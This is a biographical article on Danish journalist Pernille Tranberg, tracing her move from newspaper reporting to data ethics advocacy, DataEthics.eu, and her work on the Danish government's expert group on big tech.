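# Pernille Tranberg: Danish journalist, data ethics advocate and co-founder of DataEthics.eu

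## From newspaper reporter to writer on privacy, 1994 to 2015

Pernille Tranberg is a Danish journalist and author who writes, lectures and advises on privacy and the use of personal data. She co-founded the think tank DataEthics.eu in 2015, and from 2022 to 2024 she sat on the expert group that advised the Danish government on the largest technology companies. According to her profile on the conference site of PublicSpaces, a Dutch coalition, the press often cites her as an expert. Most of the public record of her career consists of profiles like this one, which speakers usually write or supply themselves. The fullest is a dated list of positions she has held, on the founders' page of DataEthics.eu.

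The terms personal data, data privacy and data ethics recur throughout her work. Personal data is any information that someone can tie to an identifiable person, such as a name, a diagnosis, the route their phone took yesterday or the web pages they opened. On a podcast from the design firm Designit, Tranberg described data privacy as "the right to decide who knows what about you". Data ethics is the study and practice of using personal data responsibly, including where the law leaves a choice. The main EU law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Her newspaper work and early books came before it, when an older and weaker EU directive applied.

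Digital self-defence is Tranberg's term for the steps individuals can take to limit what companies learn about them online. Data democracy, also her term, means a society in which individuals control the data about them and can share it on their own terms. The companies she has in mind are mostly big tech, the few whose platforms dominate key areas of society. Many of them earn their money by collecting user data. Two other terms matter later in her career. Digital sovereignty is a country or region's ability to run its digital systems without depending on particular foreign companies or states. Generative AI covers systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video.

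### Training and newsroom posts

Tranberg completed a business and marketing course at Niels Brock, a Copenhagen business college, in 1988. She then earned a bachelor's degree from the Danish School of Journalism in Aarhus in 1994 and a master's in journalism from Columbia University in New York in 1995. The same three dates appear in her profile in Internet Policy Review, an academic journal on internet regulation.

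From 1996 to 2005 she was a technology and investigative reporter at Politiken, one of Denmark's large national dailies. During those years, ordinary Danish households went online and Google grew from a student project into a listed company. Her profiles don't mention any specific article or investigation from Politiken, or any editorial decision from the magazine she ran next.

That magazine was Tænk ("Think"), which the Danish Consumer Council publishes. Tranberg was its editor-in-chief from 2005 to 2009. DataEthics.eu compares it to a small version of Consumer Reports in the United States or Stiftung Warentest in Germany, which test products and publish the results so that buyers can compare them. Consumers International's *Forbrugerrådet Tænk* describes the council as an independent membership organisation that aims to "make consumers a power in the market". Some of that outlook carried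 over into Tranberg's writing about data.

From 2009 to 2013 she was head of editorial development at Berlingske Media, the group that publishes Berlingske. WAN-IFRA's *How young journalists are helping Berlingske Media grow its audience* (2025) lists Berlingske among the oldest newspapers in Denmark. According to the biography published with Tranberg and Heuer's 2013 festival summary of their book *Fake It!*, she worked partly as a strategic adviser to the group's chief executive. She was also writing against the trade in personal data during this period.

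### From the possibilities of the internet to *Fake It*

Her early book on the internet, *Noget i Nettet* ("Something in the Web"), was hopeful. According to Internet Policy Review, it dealt with the many possibilities of the new medium. The journal dates it to 1996 and the festival biography to 1997. The cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it later, was then about two years old. Neither Google nor Facebook existed, and a reporter could write about the web mainly as a place to find things.

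By 2009, the year she left Tænk, she had published *De Overvågede* ("The Surveilled"). In 2012 she published *Fake It*, which she wrote with Steffan Heuer, the San Francisco correspondent of the German business magazine brand eins.

Heuer and Tranberg argue in *Fake It (English Version)*, according to the publisher's description, that Google, Facebook and Twitter charge no money but take users' personal data in return, which they mine, store and sell. The data includes tastes, interests, religion, political belief, health, sexual orientation and friends. The resulting profiles are dangerous rather than just irritating because they can be used to make decisions about people. Online behaviour may affect whether someone gets a job or a school place, or what they pay for insurance or an airline ticket. Employers plainly do look applicants up, but it is much harder to show that an airline has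 raised a fare because of one traveller's profile.

The language resembles that of a consumer magazine. The publisher of another edition, Heuer and Tranberg's *Fake It! Your Guide to Digital Self-Defense*, describes readers as getting a "raw deal" and presents a set of easy tools as the remedy.

The main advice is to use several identities. A data broker, a company that buys, combines and resells records about people, links records by matching details that recur, such as a full name, email address, date of birth or phone number. If someone signs up to a running app under one name and a dating site under another, with a separate email address for each, and gives a shop's loyalty scheme a third address and an invented birthday, the broker holds three records with little in common. Banks and tax offices need true details and have a legal claim to them, but a site that asks for a birth date before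 sending a newsletter has no such need, and giving it a made-up date does the user no harm.

In their festival summary, Tranberg and Heuer distinguish mainly between the professional self and the private one. Tranberg kept the two apart herself. In 2013 she used a false name on Facebook, and her biography directed anyone who wanted her real one to LinkedIn or Twitter. False names broke the rules of Facebook and Google, which told people to use their real names. Users who broke these rules risked losing their accounts, but Tranberg and Heuer argued that a person's identity and privacy are more important than a company's terms of service.

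Other techniques block the connections companies use to follow a reader from one site to the next. Many web pages load third-party content, such as advertisements, invisible measuring scripts or Like buttons, and each piece can set and read its own cookie. When the browser loads a Like button, Facebook can receive the address of the page even if the reader doesn't press the button. If the reader is logged in to Facebook, it can also link the visit to their name. Blocking software stops the browser from loading this content, which is what Heuer and Tranberg mean by disconnecting social buttons.

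*Why Digital Selfdefense For Individuals is essential*, a post-GDPR book chapter from DataEthics.eu, opens with a woman asking how Facebook can know that her mother has Alzheimer's when she has never mentioned it there. She is asked in reply whether she has visited an Alzheimer's website. One visit would be enough if the site carried Facebook's code, but the anecdote isn't proof that Facebook got the information that way.

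Each technique depends on the other. A false name does not disguise the browser, the phone or the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The same chapter lists IP addresses and device fingerprints among the current means of profiling. A device fingerprint is a combination of technical details, such as screen size, installed fonts and software version, rare enough to identify one machine. A company that recognises the machine can link the aliases used on it without a cookie.

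Later versions of the advice include hiding real data among fake data. DataEthics.eu's *Digital Self-defense*, a guide to tools for individuals, recommends private search engines in place of Google and Bing. For people who stay with Google, it suggests browser extensions that hide real searches among hundreds of fake ones. As with giving a false birthday, the company still collects data, but the data is worth less. It is unclear how well this works, because a determined analyst may be able to tell the real searches from the fake ones. Someone worried about a lump, for example, searches for the same few things night after night, and random queries rarely cluster like that.

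The Danish publisher People's Press published the book in 2012. A retailer lists the e-book, Heuer and Tranberg (2012), *Fake It (English Version)*, as 191 pages long and published on 28 August. A Danish version appeared the same autumn, and German and Finnish ones followed early in 2013. By Tranberg's own account on DataEthics.eu, which gives no sales figures, the book was on the bestseller lists in Denmark and Germany and went through three German editions, with a fourth due in November 2019. In July 2019 the German site datensicherheit.de, in *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Murmann’* (2019), announced that the Hamburg publisher Murmann would release a guide to digital self-defence, *Mich kriegt ihr nicht* ("You won't get me"), that autumn. This is probably the fourth edition, although the notice names only Heuer as author.

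In 2013 the pair were on the programme of South by Southwest, the technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas, with a reading from the book. That year Tranberg also spoke on digital self-defence at TEDxOxford, a locally organised event licensed by TED. She meant the talk for individuals, and she gave a newer version in 2016.

### Who should carry the burden

Critics of such advice usually say it gives the work to the people least able to do it. Users can't see most tracking, few have time to study settings, and companies employ engineers to get around blockers. *Why data protection doesn't protect data*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, makes this case in general terms and not against Tranberg. It calls privacy settings "small, fiddly levers" and says that reconstructing the whole journey of one's data would take too long. It compares individual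 effort to flying less to limit climate change, which does make a difference, but it says the real power lies with policymakers and those who process the data. The GDPR likewise places the main duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

The publisher partly concedes the point in its text for *Fake It!*, telling readers that they mostly neither notice the deal they are getting nor have a choice about it. If that is right, a book of tools will mainly reach people who have already begun to notice, and they are likely to have more time and technical confidence than others. An alias also can't prevent some kinds of exposure. A friend who uploads an address book to an app hands over every number in it, whatever settings the people listed have chosen for themselves.

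Tranberg's reasons for urging people to protect their own data changed over the years. In 2013 she and Heuer told people to act because lawmakers were "hopelessly behind" and technology companies treated personal data as a free-for-all. This implied that self-defence was a stopgap and that a good law should reduce the need for it. The later chapter from DataEthics.eu acknowledges that governments have now enacted the GDPR and that some companies have taken up data ethics. But it presents self-defence as permanently necessary alongside the law, because profiling keeps getting more advanced, with artificial intelligence and with sensors in homes, cars and cities, and because data collection continues unless people actively stop it.

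This seems right as practical advice, since a tracker blocker works immediately and a complaint to a data protection authority can take years. But a blocker's usefulness does not settle the critics' question of who ought to be responsible. The tool guide from DataEthics.eu carries a disclaimer that people use the tools on their own responsibility, which is sensible for a small organisation but also illustrates the critics' complaint. Tranberg does not appear to have thought self-defence sufficient, since in her next two posts she turned to what publishers and companies should do.

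### A trustmark for news and a post in government

She left Berlingske Media in 2013 for a journalism fellowship at the University of Southern Denmark. The university's *Camilla Mehlsen appointed new fellow at the journalism programmes at SDU* (2024) lists her as the fellow for 2013–2014. Den Fynske Bladfond, a regional newspaper foundation, funds the scheme. By 2024 the fellowship offered half a million Danish kroner and a six-month stay at the university, but the terms may have been different in her year.

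Her subject was a trustmark for news, a label that an outlet may display only if it meets published standards, much as an organic label vouches for how food was grown. DataEthics.eu records only the topic, not the design she favoured. The standards might require an outlet to correct errors openly, keep advertising apart from reporting and disclose its owners. Someone would have to inspect the outlets and withdraw the mark from those that fall short. Choosing who awards the label is difficult, because a state body that grades newspapers threatens press freedom, and publishers who grade one another have an interest in the result. A label spares readers from checking outlets themselves, whereas digital self-defence relies on people to protect themselves. As a former editor of a consumer magazine, Tranberg would have known the labelling model well.

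In 2014 Tranberg became a special consultant at the Danish Business Authority, the state agency that registers companies and administers much of their regulation. An Internet Policy Review profile from this period gives her field there as "sustainable big data". Big data means very large collections of records that companies search by computer for patterns, and "sustainable" presumably meant uses that customers and regulators would continue to accept. She later co-developed the Privacy Compass, an online tool the authority commissioned.

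Her profile for Privacy Conference 2018 in Brussels describes her as a former investigative journalist who has concentrated on data ethics and privacy since 2013. That matches the list of posts, but *De Overvågede* shows that her interest began at least four years earlier. She left the Business Authority in 2015, the year she and her co-founders started DataEthics.eu.

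## DataEthics.eu and the argument that data ethics pays

Tranberg met Gry Hasselbalch in 2013, when both were researching young people's privacy on social media and holding "crypto parties" for children and their teachers, sessions that introduce people to encryption and similar tools. They decided to write a book about alternatives to the trade in personal data. According to the *Data Ethics* page on DataEthics.eu, they and the lawyer Birgitte Kofod Olsen created the organisation while the book was under way. The site's *About* page gives the date as August 2015.

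The founders call DataEthics.eu a "thinkdotank", presumably because it is meant to act as well as think. It runs a website and a newsletter, organises conferences, takes part in European and international initiatives, and keeps lists of privacy-friendly tools for individuals and companies. They founded it out of concern that people can neither see nor control what happens to their data, and that this gives companies and institutions a power over them that is bad for democracy.

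Sources differ on who founded DataEthics.eu. The organisation's website lists Tranberg, Hasselbalch and Olsen, while Tranberg's profile for Privacy Conference 2018 names Catrine Søndergaard Byrne as one of four people who founded it in 2015. Byrne was probably a later partner, since a more specific note on the same page as the organisation's list says that Byrne joined in 2017, when Marianne Steen left, and stayed until November 2019. Steen appears in a group photograph on that page and was probably there at or near the start, although the page doesn't call her a founder.

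Tranberg handles advocacy and communications. Hasselbalch, the academic director, had run the Danish Media Council's centre on young people's safety online for a decade. She later took a doctorate in data ethics and sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020. Olsen, who chairs the organisation, has a doctorate in data protection and biometrics and was the first chair of the Danish Council for Digital Security. According to the European Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch* profile, DataEthics.eu received an honorary award from the Libre Prize in 2024.

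DataEthics.eu is legally a voluntary association with a small budget, and its team is unpaid apart from limited fees on funded projects. The Open Society Foundations network gave it a development grant in October 2018. A year later Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, paid for a white paper on data ethics in public procurement of AI. Smaller sums have come from coordinating a closed network of companies and from a Danish Industry Foundation project. DataEthics.eu refuses sponsorship from companies whose use of data it considers unethical, including Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

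That rule addresses one conflict of interest but leaves a milder one. Tranberg advises companies on data ethics through her own consultancy, and Olsen is a partner in a firm that does similar work, so both benefit if companies believe that data ethics pays.

### The case to companies

Hasselbalch and Tranberg (2016) wrote *Data Ethics: The New Competitive Advantage* to persuade companies that data ethics pays. The book has more than 50 examples of company practice. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, supported the book.

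They compare data ethics to environmental responsibility. Two decades earlier, environmental reporting was new, many companies did not take it seriously, and worried citizens had little idea what to do. Later, the law imposed duties on companies, investors asked questions, and worried citizens could buy greener products. By 2016 being green was sound business, and they expected data ethics to develop the same way, "just much faster".

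They also argue that the business of offering free services in exchange for data is weaker than it appears. Users had begun to reduce the supply of reliable data by using ad blockers and giving false birthdays, the methods of *Fake It*. Scandals also cost money. In 2014 it emerged that an IBM employee had been texting details of celebrities' card payments to the Danish gossip magazine Se & Hør, whose publisher, Aller, reportedly lost more than 4 million euros. But that case involved a leak of confidential payment records, and Google and Facebook, which tracked people openly and on a vastly larger scale, were by the authors' own account among the most lucrative online companies in the world.

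Trust turns this into an advantage. According to the book, people share more with a company they trust to look after their data, and the option of deleting it later encourages them most. A company that shows restraint should therefore end up with better data and more loyal customers. This is a slightly odd argument for a book about privacy, because it presents getting more data as part of the reward for restraint.

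They divide responsibility between regulators, businesses and individuals rather than leaving everything to the market, because companies can lawfully use data in many ways that don't serve the individual. They also concede that privacy will at first be "for the elite", people with the education and money to get it, but expect prices to fall as the market grows.

An ethical company, in their account, follows the spirit of data protection law as well as its letter. It collects only the data it needs, explains clearly what it does, and builds privacy into a product from the start, a practice engineers call privacy by design. They also offer a simple test: "Is this something I want my children to grow up with?"

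Around 2018 DataEthics.eu turned these ideas into a formal list, the *Data Ethics Principles*: the human being at the centre, individual data control, transparency, accountability and equality. Equality here means attention to people whom profiling can easily harm, such as those with financial or health problems. A questionnaire makes the principles more concrete, with questions about whether a company uses Google Analytics, which country it stores data in, and whether it predicts the behaviour of individuals or only looks for patterns.

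### Two companies from the book

SpiderOak sold online storage and backup. Ordinary cloud storage providers usually hold the encryption keys, so they can open a customer's files if an employee is curious or a court demands it. SpiderOak encrypted files so that only a password used on the customer's own computer could unlock them, a design it called "zero knowledge". Customers' privacy therefore did not depend on the staff keeping a promise. Hasselbalch and Tranberg report that SpiderOak's traffic rose by 150% in the months after June 2013, when Edward Snowden began to reveal mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The increase shows that people looked for such a service after the revelations, but not how many paid or stayed, or whether larger rivals lost any business.

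Movvo, a Portuguese company, is a harder case. It put antennas in shopping areas, picked up signals from passing phones, and sold retailers an analysis of how people moved around. Because each phone gave off a unique encrypted signal, the system could follow one phone from shop to shop. Movvo said that all the data was anonymised and that it never knew whose phone it was, and it obtained EuroPriSe, a European privacy seal. Right after describing Movvo, the authors warn that a large enough data set can make people identifiable again, for example through Wi-Fi and Bluetooth identifiers.

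The argument about trust also fits Movvo badly because its customers were retailers. The shoppers whose phones it followed had probably not heard of it and, since they bought nothing from it, had no business to withdraw. Their protection depended on whether the anonymisation worked and how strict the seal's inspectors were. The example is also hard to reconcile with the later principle of individual data control, which would give those shoppers the main say over their data.

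Hasselbalch and Tranberg say that they do not endorse the companies and that none had found the best solution. Much of what they report comes from interviews, press coverage and the companies' own websites.

### Whether customers reward privacy

The surveys in the book show a lot of worry. In a 2015 Eurobarometer poll of 28,000 Europeans, 67% were concerned about their lack of control over their data, though 71% accepted data collection as the price of many digital products. The wording of the questions makes a large difference. About four in ten were comfortable with companies using their online behaviour to tailor advertisements, but when the Danish Business Authority and the Danish Society of Engineers described the tracking, only 10% thought showing people offers from other sites they had visited was a good use of cookies.

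Behaviour is better evidence, and the authors cite two experiments involving the economist Alessandro Acquisti. In the first, people used a special search engine to buy batteries or sex toys with their own credit cards. When they saw only a list of shops, they bought the cheapest. When the results also clearly showed how well each shop protected privacy, they paid about 5% more on average to buy from the most protective ones.

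In the second, shoppers could have an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that tracked their purchases. One group was five times as likely as another to end up with the anonymous card. Hasselbalch and Tranberg attribute this to advance notice about privacy. In the published paper, Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein attribute it to which card people started with. Those who already held the anonymous card were much more likely to keep it than holders of the tracked card were to give up two dollars to switch. On that reading, the default matters more than information, which supports privacy rules more than it supports privacy as a selling point.

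A third study in the book is even harder to reconcile with the argument that data ethics pays. Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found in 2015 that nine in ten Americans did not think it fair to exchange data for a digital service. But those who knew most about the practice were more likely to accept a discount in return for their data. The researchers attributed this to resignation, since people who believe they have already lost control may as well take the discount. If so, teaching customers about tracking won't necessarily send them to a more ethical competitor.

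The evidence supports only the claim that some customers will pay a little extra for privacy when they can see the difference at the moment they buy, which they seldom can online. In the same Eurobarometer poll, only about one in five said they read privacy policies thoroughly. Tranberg seems to have known the limits. In her 2017 slides, *Dataetik*, she says that people act on their worries when it is easy, and that convenience comes first up to a "creepiness line".

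Her cases in those slides, LEGO and Apple, are better known. LEGO used no third-party cookies or Google Analytics, and encouraged children to use pseudonyms. Apple kept data on the user's device where it could. Both could afford this because they made their money from bricks and phones. A company that depends on targeted advertising for its income would have to change its business to copy them.

### The Privacy Compass and the article on monopolies

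In 2016 Tranberg and Olsen also developed the Privacy Compass (PrivacyKompasset) for the Danish Business Authority, an online test that takes companies through basic questions about handling personal data and helps them build the rules into their daily work. Before the GDPR began to apply, the Danish data protection authority issued a new edition with the Business Authority, as the law firm NJORD reported in *Der er udkommet en ny udgave af PrivacyKompasset* ("A new edition of PrivacyKompasset is out"). The test later became mostly a guide to complying with the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, lists it among the Danish resources on its *Denmark* page.

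*The free space for data monopolies in Europe is shrinking*, which the political website openDemocracy published on 1 December 2016, also focuses on law. The Green European Journal's *Pernille Tranberg* page lists the article under her name, but the openDemocracy link in DataEthics.eu's *Press Coverage* (2016) names Hasselbalch as well, and the text refers to "our book".

Hasselbalch and Tranberg begin with Nettby, a Norwegian social network with more than 800,000 users and nine employees. It expanded to Sweden and planned to cover the rest of Europe, but closed in 2010. Hyves in the Netherlands, which had over 10 million users at its peak, closed in 2013, and Denmark's Arto followed in 2016. Hasselbalch and Tranberg grant that the American companies succeeded partly because they were more innovative, but give more weight to uneven enforcement. They argue that European authorities let Facebook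 obtain consent in ways they would never have allowed a local company to, and that Norwegian schools blocked Nettby but not Facebook.

They may be right about the enforcement, but it probably didn't decide the outcome. A social network becomes more useful to each user as more of their friends join, so a service that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, however it collects consent. The article doesn't discuss this. It predicts that if the EU enforced its new regulation equally against foreign and European companies, and backed it with competition and consumer law, the market would become fairer and respect for privacy would give companies an edge "in the long run".

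This seems to change the book's thesis to say that data ethics pays once regulators have stopped less scrupulous competitors from profiting by ignoring the rules. GDPR enforcement did not go especially well in its first years. France's regulator fined Google in January 2019, but a year later DataEthics.eu headlined its assessment *GDPR Still More Words Than Action* (2020).

### The charge of ethics washing

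Critics use the term "ethics washing" for talk of ethics that makes a company look responsible and helps it delay binding rules. Wagner (2018) warns in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments often treat ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. The paper focuses on AI and does not single out Tranberg.

Taylor and Dencik discuss her book in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), which draws on interviews and on fieldwork in technology firms and at policy events between 2014 and 2019. They call Hasselbalch and Tranberg's argument "perhaps the most recognisable narrative" of the corporate approach. They object that this kind of ethics exists to win consumers' trust before strong regulation has made the companies trustworthy. Ethics codes also tend to address individual employees, but they don't cover what employees should do if they follow every rule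 about consent and confidentiality and the company's business model still violates people's rights.

They cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who told the European Parliament in 2019 that the Commission's expert group on AI had spent months on "non-negotiable red lines" until industry participants insisted on removing the phrase. Hasselbalch of DataEthics.eu sat on that group. Nothing in the account suggests that she took industry's side, but it shows how little influence a member of such a group may have.

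DataEthics.eu takes the charge of ethics washing seriously. In *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, it summarised Wagner's paper and the six minimum criteria he proposes for any ethics scheme, including independent outside oversight and a guarantee that ethics will not replace fundamental rights. It replies that data ethics starts where the law stops, and its principles take the GDPR and European human rights law as the minimum. Hasselbalch repeated the point in DataEthics.eu's *What is Data Ethics?* (2020), where she raised the question of ethics washing herself. According to DataEthics.eu's *FAQ Principles of Data Ethics*, a company may earn money from data, but financial interests can never override human rights.

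This answers Wagner on rights. It also implicitly drops the commercial argument, because a duty that holds whatever it costs doesn't need to be an advantage. The reply on oversight is weaker. Companies fill in the questionnaire themselves, including the question of whether an independent third party can audit their data processing, and there is no pass mark. A company could still work through the five principles and mention them in its annual report without changing anything it does. DataEthics.eu has itself pointed out the lack of independent auditing in a government-backed Danish data seal.

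In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) notes that some scholars warn against rejecting ethics altogether because of ethics washing, and he partly blames the usual focus on principles and dilemmas for the problem. Hasselbalch's academic work has moved in the more political direction his title suggests. She now treats data ethics largely as the study of who gains power from data systems, and less as a source of competitive advantage.

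### From ethical companies to individual control

In September 2021 DataEthics.eu released Tranberg's free booklet *A Data Democracy Comes With Individual Data Control*. In *New Book*, the post announcing it, she accepts that various offices and firms will still hold pieces of a person's data, but wants the individual to hold the full profile and decide on its uses. The 2016 book already had a chapter on personal data stores, and DataEthics.eu's *In a Data Democracy Individuals Control Their Own Data* set out the idea in 2019, but in 2021 it became the main argument.

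The tool for this is the personal data store, an account in which someone gathers copies of their data from many services. The GDPR gives people a right to a usable copy of data they have provided. They load that copy into the store and let others see selected parts. Tranberg's examples are a doctor who reads a patient's calorie counter, a tax office that checks a commute against phone location data before granting a deduction, and a woman who donates her fertility app records to science.

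Tranberg changed her mind about data ownership. In her 2017 slides, she promised individuals ownership of their data. By 2021 she wrote that nobody owns it, "not even you", just as nobody can own another person's body, and that "control" is the better word. In her view, a company that makes an anonymised analysis with people's approval does own the insights from it.

Asking a company for a copy of personal data doesn't make it delete the original, so the store may only add another place where the data is kept. Voluntary disclosure can also become expected. Once most commuters show the tax office their location data, anyone who declines may have to explain why. DataEthics.eu itself warns, in *Users Can Take Back Their Data in A PDS*, that some stores will probably fail to protect privacy because of their business model or the way they are organised.

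Other critics think control over data should not rest with individuals. In the law journal article *Democratic Data*, Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to relate people to one another across a population, and that proposals for individual control miss this. In an example from the 2016 book, the American retailer Target built an algorithm that identified pregnant customers from their purchases. A shop can learn such a pattern from customers who share their data and then apply it to others, whatever the first group thought they were agreeing to. *Individual, collective and intermediated*, from the United Nations Development Programme, describes the alternatives of data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together, and intermediaries who decide on people's behalf.

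Tranberg's answer, as far as she gave one, was that responsibility should be shared. In *A Data Democracy Is a Shared Responsibility* (November 2021), she asked companies to go beyond the law. For example, she said a shop that sells medicines should not use third-party cookies that reveal to the advertising industry who buys them. She compared choosing good digital services to buying climate-friendly goods, and wrote that big tech listens most to its users. As evidence, she said Apple had got Facebook to act where American regulators had not. But Apple has more power than an ordinary user because it controls which apps can run on an iPhone. It is also one of the companies whose money DataEthics.eu won't take.

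## The Danish government's expert group on big tech, 2022 to 2024

Tranberg's 2021 appeal for shared responsibility relied on companies choosing to go beyond the law. She soon joined a Danish government expert group that was to suggest what the law should require. The government set up the group under an August 2021 initiative on competition and consumer protection. Copenhagen Business School's *Third report from government expert group, headed by MSC Professor Mikkel Flyverbom* (2025) dates the group to 2021. SODAS (2023), a centre for social data science at the University of Copenhagen, dates it to 2022, probably because the members started work then.

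The minister for industry and business appointed the chair and members personally, at first for two years, and the ministry ran the secretariat. The group had only an advisory role. Its mandate was to discuss how big tech's business model affects Danish society, propose ways to strengthen democratic control over it, and consider whether each problem called for national or EU action. Other ministers could also bring the group specific dilemmas.

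Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, chaired the expert group. Its first report lists 11 members, none of whom represented a big tech company. They included Pernille Tranberg of DataEthics, researchers in AI and social data, a human rights specialist, a regional broadcaster and campaigners on children and technology.

The three reports are joint work, and the first doesn't record who proposed what. In it, the members say they all agreed that regulation and enforcement had to "dramatically move up a gear", and this is the most that can be attributed to Tranberg personally from that report. The school pilots in the third report also appear in DataEthics.eu's *Recommendations on how to meet soft power*, but that doesn't prove she brought them to the group. In the same list, DataEthics.eu asks experts in official groups to declare their political and financial interests,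 a rule that would cover Tranberg too, since she sells advice on data ethics.

### The first report: business models

The group published its first report in Danish in June 2023 and in English a month later, as *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023). The report describes a business model in which people give up their data in exchange for free services, an account that would have been familiar to readers of *Fake It*.

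The group's remedy was different, relying mainly on regulators. The group argued that the vast majority of users cannot possibly keep track of what the companies collect, and that digital education makes sense only alongside structural rules. Critics make a similar argument about digital self-defence, and Tranberg was now endorsing a programme based on it.

Three of the 13 recommendations deal with data collection. The first would raise from 13 to 16 the age at which children can consent to the processing of their data. The GDPR lets each country set this age between 13 and 16, and companies that rely on consent need parental consent for younger children. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland had already chosen 16.

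Another recommendation is a right to decline data harvesting. People who refused tracking and profiling could still use the service, in an app or a browser. The group wrote that, at the time, they had to accept the terms or stay away. The recommendation doesn't deal with price, so a company could charge a monthly fee for the untracked version. That would resemble the privacy "for the elite" that Hasselbalch and Tranberg had worried about in 2016.

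The third is about enforcement. Most big tech companies have their European base in Ireland, so a Danish regulator generally has to ask the Irish one to act, even when the people harmed are Danes. The group wanted the European Commission to enforce the GDPR against big tech, as it already does with two newer EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act on competition. Hasselbalch and Tranberg had complained about uneven enforcement in their article on data monopolies seven years earlier. The Irish regulator had, however, fined Instagram 405 million euros over its handling of children's data.

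The group also wanted platforms to switch off autoplay, notifications and algorithmic feeds by default. Users could turn them back on only one at a time, so that nobody could accept them all with one click. A "neutrality button" would clear what the platform had inferred about someone and show posts in chronological order. The report's summary also lists a time limit on children's use of social media, but the detailed proposal is only for a notification after, for example, two hours, with an enforced break as a further option to consider.

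The argument about defaults is probably the strongest part of the group's case. In the gift-card experiment that Hasselbalch and Tranberg cited in 2016, people tended to keep whichever card they started with, and the same inertia now benefits the platforms. The evidence of harm is weaker. The group reported that Danes aged 16 and 17 spent almost five and a half hours a day on social media, but it conceded that research on well-being gives no clear picture, and it based its case on precaution.

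The ban on profiling is the most far-reaching recommendation, but its scope is unclear. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to work out what someone is like or may do next. The group first calls for a blanket ban on profiling on big tech services, which would end personalised feeds. It then explains the proposal as extending the Digital Services Act's ban on profiling-based advertising aimed at minors to people of all ages. That version would stop only the advertising. The group probably meant this narrower ban, since a button for resetting a personalised feed would be pointless if the law allowed no such feeds. Members of the European Parliament had earlier tried for a general ban, but the act as passed protects adults only from advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as their health, religion or political opinions.

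YouTube's age limit was 13, yet a Gallup survey found that 70% of Danish children aged 7 to 12 used the site. The group therefore asked for effective age verification, perhaps in the app store. This demand is awkward for a privacy advocate, because a platform can't identify children without checking adults as well. In Copenhagen Business School's *Expert group ready to tighten social media regulations*, Flyverbom pointed to a planned European digital ID that could confirm someone's age without passing on other private information. He accepted that children would get around it, just as some get hold of whisky, but thought society should still send the message.

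### The consent age rises to 15

Erhvervsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 114 alm. del* (2023), the business ministry's September answer to a parliamentary committee, labels all 13 recommendations "pursued". For 11 of them, this mainly meant working through the EU. The government would look for like-minded countries, contribute to a Commission review of consumer law, or raise the matter during Denmark's EU presidency in the second half of 2025. The ministry promised national bills on only two, the consent age and age verification.

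By August 2024 the government had raised the age at which children can consent to data processing from 13 to 15 on the basis of the group's advice, as the minister, Morten Bødskov, told parliament in Erhvervsministeriet's *Besvarelse af DIU alm. del spørgsmål 202* (2024). He didn't explain why the government had chosen 15 rather than the recommended 16. This is the clearest legal change to come out of the group's work, but it is modest, because consent is only one of the legal grounds on which a company can process data. A contract with the user is another. Bødskov was already looking into a ban on contracts between social media companies and children under 15 to stop these children from opening accounts without their parents' consent, which the higher consent age evidently hadn't done.

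His answer is also relevant to the group's complaint about enforcement. The Danish authority responsible for the Digital Services Act had received 52 complaints in about six months, mostly about very large platforms and search engines, and typically from people whose accounts had been closed. It had passed two larger cases to the Commission and the Irish regulator. One was about fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that used well-known Danish television hosts. The other was about the Chinese shopping platform Temu and began with a complaint from several consumer organisations, including the Danish Consumer Council, whose magazine Tranberg once edited.

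### The second report: artificial intelligence

The group presented its second report on 29 February 2024. Like the first, it made 13 recommendations, this time on how big tech develops and uses AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the aim was to use AI's potential for growth, welfare and public services and to limit its misuse.

The recommendations cover four themes, which are credible information, children, copyright and market dominance. All four were already disputes about platforms, and generative AI changes each of them. The expert group had warned in its first report that generative AI and chatbots were speeding up the use of platforms to spread false information. A company that offers both the tool that makes a fake picture and the network that spreads it can hardly claim that it only carries other people's content. Protecting children is difficult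 because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody can review its answers beforehand as a film board reviews a film.

Copyright holders have trouble finding out whether their work was used to train AI. A newspaper usually can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether the developer trained it on the paper's articles, so it has little leverage in negotiations. Market dominance is a problem because the companies that sell AI also own much of the computing power it runs on, and a smaller developer may have to rent servers from a competitor.

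The group explicitly left out artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). This presumably kept its work focused on products already on the market and rules a ministry could draft.

### The third report and what Tranberg wanted added

The third and last report, dated November 2024, came out on 12 December and dealt with digital infrastructure. Flyverbom objected that the big tech companies controlling this infrastructure care mainly about technical development and profit, and don't necessarily prioritize children or democratic values.

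The report sets out seven principles. In DataEthics.eu's *The Concrete Advice We Gave The Government on Big Tech*, Tranberg went through them and spelled out what she called "slightly indirect hidden advice", so her version is blunter than the report in places.

The first principle is that Denmark needs an overview of big tech's influence on its digital infrastructure, and the group proposed a temporary council to provide one. The second is that data should be accessible in ways that benefit individuals and society. The group wanted Danes to know more about their right to move their data, and mentioned a foundation that runs a secure system for sharing it. This is close to Tranberg's idea of data democracy. The third is that alternatives must have room to grow, with help from procurement rules and investment.

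The fourth is that nobody should have to use big tech's services to get information or take part in social, cultural and democratic life. The fifth and sixth would free the public sector and schools from dependence on these companies, and the seventh is about safe online trade.

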